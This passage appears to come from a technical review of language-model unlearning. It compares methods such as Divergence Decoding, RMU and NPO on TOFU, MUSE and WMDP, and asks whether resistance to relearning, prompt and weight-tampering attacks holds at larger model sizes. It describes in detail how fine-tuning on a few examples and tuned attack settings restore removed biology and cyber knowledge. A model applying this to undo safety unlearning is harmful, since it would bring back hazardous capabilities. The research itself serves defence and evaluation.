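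A second version blocks the k tokens on which the small models disagree most in the unwanted direction. With k = 1, it would block Oslo and leave Paris with a probability of 0.73 and Rome with 0.27.

Merchant and Levy tested both versions on an 8B Llama model with the 10% TOFU forget set. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, which come from OpenUnlearning.

| | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
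|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Linear, 1B auxiliaries, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Linear, 3B auxiliaries, α = 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Blocking, 1B auxiliaries, k = 20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Blocking, 3B auxiliaries, k = 20 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
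| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The linear version comes very close to the retrained model, and tripling the size of the auxiliary models makes little difference. The blocking version has a higher combined score but overshoots the retrained model on memorisation. On the news version of MUSE, moving from 1.3B to 2.7B auxiliary models helped more.

Merchant and Levy also tried trigram models, which predict each token from counts of what followed the previous two and take almost no compute to run. These worked surprisingly well in some MUSE tests but failed almost completely on TOFU, so they are probably useful only for blocking verbatim copying.

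The method needs no training settings for the large model, but α or k must still be chosen. Suriyakumar and colleagues, whose UCD method uses the same linear formula, show when one value of α is enough. For every token, the difference between the small models must be the same multiple, m, of the difference between the large model and its retrained version. Setting α = 1/m then reproduces the retrained model exactly. A small model that has learned the texts less strongly has a lower m and needs a higher α.

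This fits the TOFU results, where the best α fell from 1.5 to 1.2 with larger auxiliaries, but on MUSE questions it rose from 0.8 to 1.0. The exact value may not matter much, since the combined score on TOFU stayed between 0.74 and 0.78 for every α tested from 1.3 to 4.0 with 1B auxiliaries. However, utility fell from 1.00 to 0.82 in those tests.

There is less evidence on larger target models. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 7B auxiliary models to steer Llama-2-13B. On MUSE news, the steered model scored 20.5 for verbatim text and 43.9 for retained knowledge, compared with 21.0 and 46.2 for the retrained model. They report that the method needs four H200 GPUs for Llama-2-70B. Merchant and Levy ran models of up to 80B to measure compute, but did not measure unlearning on them.

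Two auxiliary models of size n increase the compute needed to run a large model of size N by a fraction of about 2n/N. Two 1B auxiliaries add 25% for an 8B model but only 3% for a 70B model. Suriyakumar and colleagues' two 7B auxiliaries more than double the compute needed to run a 13B model.

A requirement that is harder to meet is a small model that has never seen the forget set. This is easy with TOFU because its facts are invented, but Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the Harry Potter version of MUSE because they could not obtain such a model. The same problem would arise with hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

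### Why the large model still has the knowledge

Divergence Decoding changes only the large model's logits, not its weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the auxiliaries and get the original answers. The method can work for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it can't protect a model with public weights.

To change the weights, Merchant and Levy trained the large model to imitate its own corrected predictions on the forget set. On TOFU this gave a combined score of 0.73, lower than the linear version but higher than NPO and RMU. However, this training step reintroduces the settings that the method had avoided. Merchant and Levy searched over learning rates and temperatures (a setting that smooths the predictions), and good values were harder to find on MUSE than on TOFU.

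Training the corrected behaviour into the model saves compute only with heavy use. By their formula, a 70B model with 1B auxiliaries and ten epochs of training has to process about 1,060 times as many tokens as the forget set contains before the training takes less compute than running the auxiliaries. This figure excludes the compute needed to find the settings.

### Other small-to-large methods

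*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) also adds the difference between two small models' logits to a large model's logits, but trains the small models differently. They start as identical copies, so the difference is initially zero. Training then updates one copy with an ordinary unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent, applied to the combined output of all three models. The large model stays frozen but has to run during training.

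*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) needs only one assistant model, which learns the forget set and unlearns the retain set. The method then subtracts the assistant's logits from the large model's. The paper argues that offset unlearning can still produce degenerate text because it trains with the usual forget loss.

Both methods tune the learning rate, training length and loss weights on a small model, which takes little compute, but both still require choosing a strength for the correction. They did poorly in Merchant and Levy's TOFU tests, which shows that a small-to-large method can fail even when the large model's weights are untouched. Offset unlearning had a combined score of 0.28, with a utility of 0.13, and the single-assistant method scored 0.40.

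Offset unlearning also requires the small models to share the large model's tokenizer, as *SoK* points out. Merchant and Levy avoided this restriction in Divergence Decoding by matching tokens on their text. With auxiliaries from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families, the best combined scores on TOFU were 0.56 to 0.59, compared with 0.85 for auxiliaries from the large model's own family. The best α also rose to 2.4 to 3.0, so changing the auxiliary's family means retuning α.

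### Changing the prompt

Another approach changes the input instead of the weights or logits. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses a classifier to flag prompts that concern the forget set, then adds noise to the vectors that represent their tokens. The large model needs no training, so there is no learning rate or retain weight to retune for its size. The amount of noise and the classifier's settings still have to be chosen.

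The paper reports one test of whether models with a few billion to hundreds of billions of parameters could repeat a prompt exactly. All of them could repeat a clean prompt, but none could repeat a corrupted one, although they still produced answers. This suggests that the corruption hides the prompt from large models as well as small ones. It doesn't show that the same amount of noise gives equally good unlearning at every size, because the test measures neither forgetting nor answer quality.

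In Merchant and Levy's tests on the 8B model, corrupted prompts had a combined score of 0.65, close to NPO and RMU, with a utility of 0.62. As with Divergence Decoding, anyone with the weights can bypass the method by running the model without the classifier.

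## Whether robustness measured at 7B holds at larger sizes

An unlearned model that scores at chance on WMDP can give the right answers again after a little further training. Researchers have measured this recovery mostly on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far their results apply to a 70B model.

The WMDP paper's best-known evidence of robustness and its clearest failure come from models of different sizes. Li and colleagues' automated search for adversarial prompts failed against the unlearned Yi-34B, but further training restored the cyber score of an unlearned Mistral-7B. The two attacks were of different types, so these results don't show that larger models are more robust. The Mistral model had also been unlearned with the method's first release, not the final version of RMU. Li and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their threat model because a company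 that keeps its weights private can run unlearning as the last step before it offers the model to users.

### Prompt attacks on the largest models

The prompt search against Yi-34B ran for over seven hours on one GPU without success. Dang and colleagues explain why such a search can fail even if the knowledge is still in the model. The search uses gradients to estimate which prompt changes would bring the output closer to a target answer. RMU gives every forget-set token nearly the same hidden state, so changing the prompt barely changes the output and the gradients provide almost no useful information. Dang and colleagues analysed Zephyr-7B, but their argument doesn't depend on model size. The Yi-34B result is therefore evidence that RMU blocks this type of attack, but not that the knowledge is gone.

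Tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or hidden states, can succeed where prompt attacks fail. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for five of the methods. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduced ELM, which can include a loss term that encourages fluent text. Representation rerouting, like RMU, disturbs hidden states. TAR trains the model against simulated tampering.

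| | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% (no unlearning) | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompt attacks raised the RMU model's accuracy by 8 points, and tampering by 31. Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. TAR held up best, but its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, so its low accuracy after the attacks may partly reflect general damage to the model. Since Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune the unlearned Yi-34B, its resistance to prompt attacks is weak evidence that it would resist relearning.

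*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that simple changes to biology questions raised the accuracy of an even larger unlearned model, an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, by up to 29%. Mixtral-8x7B has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. If the 29% is a relative increase on the 34.0% that Li and colleagues reported, accuracy rose to about 44%, still well below the original model's 74.8%. On Zephyr-7B, one version of the altered questions left a gap of only 2.2 points between the original and unlearned models.

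*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts. Such an attacker is too weak for evaluating models with public weights.

### Relearning at 7 to 16 billion parameters

Relearning attacks have worked against all the standard methods at this scale. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) unlearned Llama-3.1-8B with RMU, retrained it on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Cyber accuracy rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, compared with 57.6% before unlearning, so the attack recovered about 90% of the accuracy RMU had removed. For biology, it recovered 62%. Since the attack data didn't contain the tested facts, the model had probably kept most of them.

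A relearning attack can succeed with very little data. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten forget-set examples. Its biology accuracy was then 48.4%, compared with 64.6% for the original Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues had found almost no hazardous knowledge with linear probes in RMU models of several sizes, so a probe's failure to find knowledge is poor evidence that a model will resist relearning.

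The form of the attacker's data also affects recovery. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that, with RMU on Zephyr-7B, training on raw text gave results about 5% higher on average than training on multiple-choice questions. A test that uses only one form may therefore understate recovery.

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of these failures. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, gave each unlearning method 30 tuning trials and chose the settings that left the least knowledge after relearning. They compared the methods at the same small amount of general damage on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.4 billion of its 15.7 billion parameters for each token. Their own method, RepSelect, lowered the probability of the forgotten answers after relearning 4 to 40 times as much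 as the best of five standard methods, which included RMU, NPO and SimNPO.

Sondej and colleagues also found that models unlearned for longer forgot more before the attack but were less robust to it. A training length chosen for the lowest forget score may therefore be a poor choice for robustness, even if it transfers to another model size.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested RMU on Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with the same layer numbers and steering coefficient. They then trained both models on retain-set text only.

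| WMDP cyber accuracy | Original | After RMU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.6% | 27.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.2% |

With the same settings, RMU removed 90% of Zephyr's accuracy above chance but only 31% of that of the larger model, the 14B Qwen. Relearning then restored 88% of the lost accuracy in Zephyr and 70% in Qwen. The lower recovery in Qwen doesn't mean that it was more robust, because it had forgotten too little for the relearning test to be informative.

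After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen's cyber accuracy was 24.5%, and relearning raised it only to 27.5%. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 72.6% during unlearning. Chen and colleagues classify the model as degenerate and leave it out of their ranking, even though these results look like strong robustness at 14B. Its free-form answers may be damaged in ways MMLU doesn't measure.

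### Tests by model size

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cover smaller models trained from scratch, with medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The table lists both with the other recovery tests.

| Model | Study | Type of test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61M to 1.8B | Rathi and Radford | Fine-tuning | RMU became less robust with size |
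| 113M to 1.03B | Glarou and Jaggi | Fine-tuning | Slightly less data undid RMU in larger models |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Similar final recovery from RMU under the strongest attack |
| Mistral-7B | Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Cyber score recovered |
| Zephyr-7B | Tian and Zhou | Fine-tuning, ten examples | RMU biology accuracy reached 48.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | Qian and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Raw text was the stronger attack |
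| Zephyr-7B | Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | RMU cyber accuracy rose from 27.0% to 42.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | SimNPO resisted better than NPO |
| 7B model on MUSE books | Di Gennaro and colleagues | Rounding of weights | Verbatim score after SimNPO rose from 0 to 71.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Che and colleagues | Prompts and tampering | RMU biology accuracy reached 34% and 57% |
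| Llama-3.1-8B | Xiao and colleagues | Fine-tuning | RMU cyber accuracy rose from 28.7% to 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15.7B) | Sondej and colleagues | Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt | RepSelect resisted far better than five standard methods |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | RMU cyber accuracy rose from 47.9% to 55.2% |
| Yi-34B | Li and colleagues | Optimised prompts | No recovery from two prompts in 2,500 steps |
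| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* | Altered prompts | RMU biology accuracy rose by up to 29% |

Preprint searches for unlearning work on Llama 70B and Qwen 72B found no recovery test at 65B or above. The searches did not cover gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight mixture-of-experts model, or larger models of that type, so such tests may exist.

Both tests above 16B in the table are prompt attacks, so the table has no relearning tests above that size. The largest dense model in the relearning tests is Qwen2.5-14B, about a fifth the size of a 70B model. Results from Divergence Decoding and corrupted prompts can't replace relearning tests on larger models, because both methods leave the large model's weights unchanged.

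### Studies that vary model size

Most rows of the table differ in data, unlearning method and attack as well as size. The three studies of small models give better comparisons because each used the same kind of test at several sizes.

Glarou and Jaggi first removed medical documents from the training data, then applied RMU to the finished models. They measured how many tokens of medical text a model needed to predict such text as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. They also tested DETER, which adds occasional gradient ascent steps on medical text throughout the original training.

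| Fine-tuning tokens needed, in millions | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1.03B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

RMU took slightly fewer tokens to undo as models grew. Filtered models without RMU also needed fewer tokens at larger sizes, so some of the decline probably comes from larger models learning medicine faster. Compared with filtering alone, RMU multiplied the required tokens by 1.34 in the smallest model and 1.47 in the largest.

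Whether robustness rises or falls with model size depends partly on whether the attack is measured by its absolute compute or relative to the model's original training. The attack on the largest RMU model took about eight times as much compute as the attack on the smallest, because compute per token grows with model size. However, Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the attack shrank from about 0.0075% of the original training data for the smallest model to 0.0007% for the largest.

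Rathi and Radford found a clearer decline. Between 61M and 1.8B, RMU lost robustness with size faster than data filtering did. They report that filtering was ten times as robust as the unlearning method they tested, while in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, token-level filtering needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU. The results probably differ because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models already trained without most of the medical text, which had less hidden knowledge to recover than an ordinary released model would have.

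Chen and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on TOFU. The table shows how much extraction strength on the forget set rose after further training on retain texts, forget texts or both. The values are averages over three forget-set sizes.

| Rise in extraction strength, 1B → 3B | Retain texts | Forget texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
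| Gradient difference | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| NPO | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| RMU | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.64 → 0.70 |

RMU seems much more robust at 3B when the attacker uses only one kind of text, but slightly less robust when the attacker uses both. Someone who ran only the two attacks with one kind of text would have concluded that RMU's robustness increases with size. Gradient difference became less robust under all three attacks, and NPO's robustness stayed about the same under the strongest attack.

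These differences may be partly due to chance. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues tested a second RMU version of the same 1B model with the 10% forget set. Training on retain texts raised the first version's extraction strength from 0.06 to 0.29 but left the second at 0.04. Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU because tests on facts added through fine-tuning may overestimate robustness.

### Attacks also need tuning

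A poor choice of an attack's learning rate, training length, optimiser or data can make a fragile model look robust. Chen and colleagues varied these settings on the 1B model. The next table gives extraction strength after one pass over both kinds of text, with learning rates as multiples of the lowest one tested.

| Attacker's learning rate | Before attack | 1× | 2× | 4× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
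| RMU | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Retrained model | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Utility of the RMU model | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Doubling the lowest rate turned a failed attack on RMU into a successful one. The highest rate recovered little and damaged the model. Recovery peaked at 4× for RMU and 10× for NPO, so using a single attack rate can distort a comparison between unlearning methods even at one model size.

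The choice of optimiser made a similar difference. At one fixed learning rate, the RMU model's extraction strength after the attack ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 across five optimisers. Chen and colleagues judged three of the five ineffective as attacks because they either recovered nothing or destroyed the model's utility. Optimisers often need different learning rates, so a stronger test would tune the learning rate for each one.

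The training data mattered just as much. Training this RMU model on the forget texts alone or the retain texts alone left it at about 0.04, while training it on both raised it to 0.46. The retain texts make up nine tenths of the combined data, so extra training steps can't explain the difference.

All of these tests were at 1B, but the sensitivity to learning rate is a reason to retune the attack at every size. As with unlearning itself, a rate that works at 7B could be too high at 70B. The attack would then damage the model and recover little, which someone could mistake for robustness. An attack that doesn't run long enough at the new size could also understate recovery.

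Glarou and Jaggi chose the attacker's learning rate and schedule separately for each model, and Rathi and Radford did the same for the learning rate. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate and training length for models from 1B to 14B in their main tests, so an attacker with settings chosen for Qwen2.5-14B might exceed the 70% recovery they measured.

A badly tuned attack usually understates recovery, so a successful attack at 7B is better evidence about 70B than a failed one. The main exception is a long attack that teaches the knowledge from scratch. After ten passes over both kinds of text, the RMU model reached an extraction strength of 1.00 and the NPO model 0.82, but the retrained model, which had never been trained on the forget set, also reached 0.37. This effect could be stronger in larger models, which often learn new facts faster. A robustness test at 70B would therefore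 need either a retrained model for comparison or test questions that the attack data doesn't answer.

### Reasons to expect less robustness in larger models

One reason robustness measured at 7B may not hold at larger sizes is that RMU changes only three layers, a smaller share of a deeper model, while relearning can change every layer. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) suggests that this mismatch may make RMU less robust. The paper's remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, trains the model so that small weight changes have less effect on what it has unlearned. This improved every method tested, but worked best with NPO.

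Comparisons between methods give this argument some support. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted relearning better than RMU and representation rerouting. Models unlearned with RMU also recovered most in Chen and colleagues' strongest test. But in Che and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, tampering brought the model unlearned with gradient difference back to 67% and the RMU model only to 57%. These methods also differ in ways other than the number of layers they change.

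The share of layers changed may not be the right measure, because an attacker has to undo RMU's changes in three layers whether the model has 32 layers or 80. The extra unchanged layers in a larger model could help compensate for the damage, but none of these studies tested this by varying the number of changed layers at several model sizes.

Larger models might also store a fact in more places, so that unlearning blocks one way of retrieving it but leaves others. Krishnan and colleagues found a widening gap between question answering and biography completion, which fits this explanation, but their experiment measured what remained after unlearning, not how quickly relearning restored the answers.

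The most directly supported reason that robustness measured at 7B may not hold at larger sizes is that larger models learn faster. Among Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, the larger ones needed fewer tokens to learn medicine, even without RMU. If this trend continues, restoring a missing subject will take less data for a 70B model than for a 7B model, even if unlearning works equally well on both.

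### Reasons to expect the same or more robustness

The leading explanation for relearning doesn't depend directly on model size. Xiao and colleagues split hidden states into independent directions and found that a few of them account for most of the variation between texts. Standard unlearning mainly changes these dominant directions. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along direction k that an attack reverses:

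$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here σₖ² is the variance along direction k, T is the number of attack steps and a is a positive constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 21% along a direction with a tenth of the variance. In measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, recovery along the dominant directions was often above 90%.

Sondej and colleagues found the same weakness in a different way. They measured how much of each weight change fell within the 50 strongest directions in the forget-set activations. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack, 33% to 41% for standard unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. The standard methods therefore change much the same directions as the attack that reverses them.

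If the variation in a 70B model is also concentrated in a few directions, RMU and NPO should be about as easy to undo as they are at 8B. Variation spread more evenly across directions might slow recovery, but these studies did not measure how it is distributed at 70B.

Relearning also appears in very small models. Qian and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on two simple tasks, unlearned both and then retrained it on one. Accuracy on the other task rose from 0.33 to 0.76, compared with 0.91 before unlearning. They propose that ordinary unlearning suppresses everything in the forget set through a single mechanism, so removing it for one part also removes it for the rest. A model with no transformer layers showed little or no such effect, so some depth seems necessary.

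Robustness could rise with model size if larger models separate forget and retain texts better, which would let unlearning target the unwanted knowledge more selectively. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* reports that ELM no longer needed its fluency loss in larger models, and attributes this to more precise internal classifiers. However, this finding concerns the quality of unlearning rather than its resistance to attack.

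The results for DETER are the best evidence that larger models can be more robust. An attacker needed 3 times as many fine-tuning tokens against DETER as against filtering alone at 113M parameters, and 20 times as many at 1.03B. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models develop separate representations of medicine earlier in training, so suppression can become selective sooner. Applying RMU after training brought no comparable gain. Robust removal may therefore be easier in larger models for methods that act during the original training, but not for standard unlearning.

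### Predicting robustness without an attack

Chen and colleagues propose a score that could in principle be computed for a 70B model without fine-tuning it. The forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter more for forget texts than for retain texts. For the weight W from input j to output i, it defines

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

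where xᶠ and xʳ measure how active the input is on forget and retain texts. A weight of 0.5 whose input is three times as active on forget texts has F = 1.5 and R = 0.17. With D as the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the score is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

A higher score predicts less recovery. An attacker who trains only on retain texts can barely change weights whose inputs are inactive on those texts, so the changes unlearning made to those weights should survive. This argument is weaker if the attacker also has forget texts.

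Under the attack with both kinds of text, the rank correlation between FRAG and recovery was −0.92 at 1B and −0.72 at 3B, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The total distance the weights had moved was a worse predictor, with correlations of −0.56 and −0.17. Computing FRAG took 25 seconds for the 1B model and about four minutes for Qwen2.5-14B, so the time needed at 70B should be manageable.

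FRAG mainly distinguishes methods that change a few selected weights from those that make small changes to many. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU all scored close to zero, even though relearning recovered very different amounts of knowledge after each. The score can therefore show that standard unlearning of a 70B model was unselective, but it can't reliably show which of these methods would best resist relearning.
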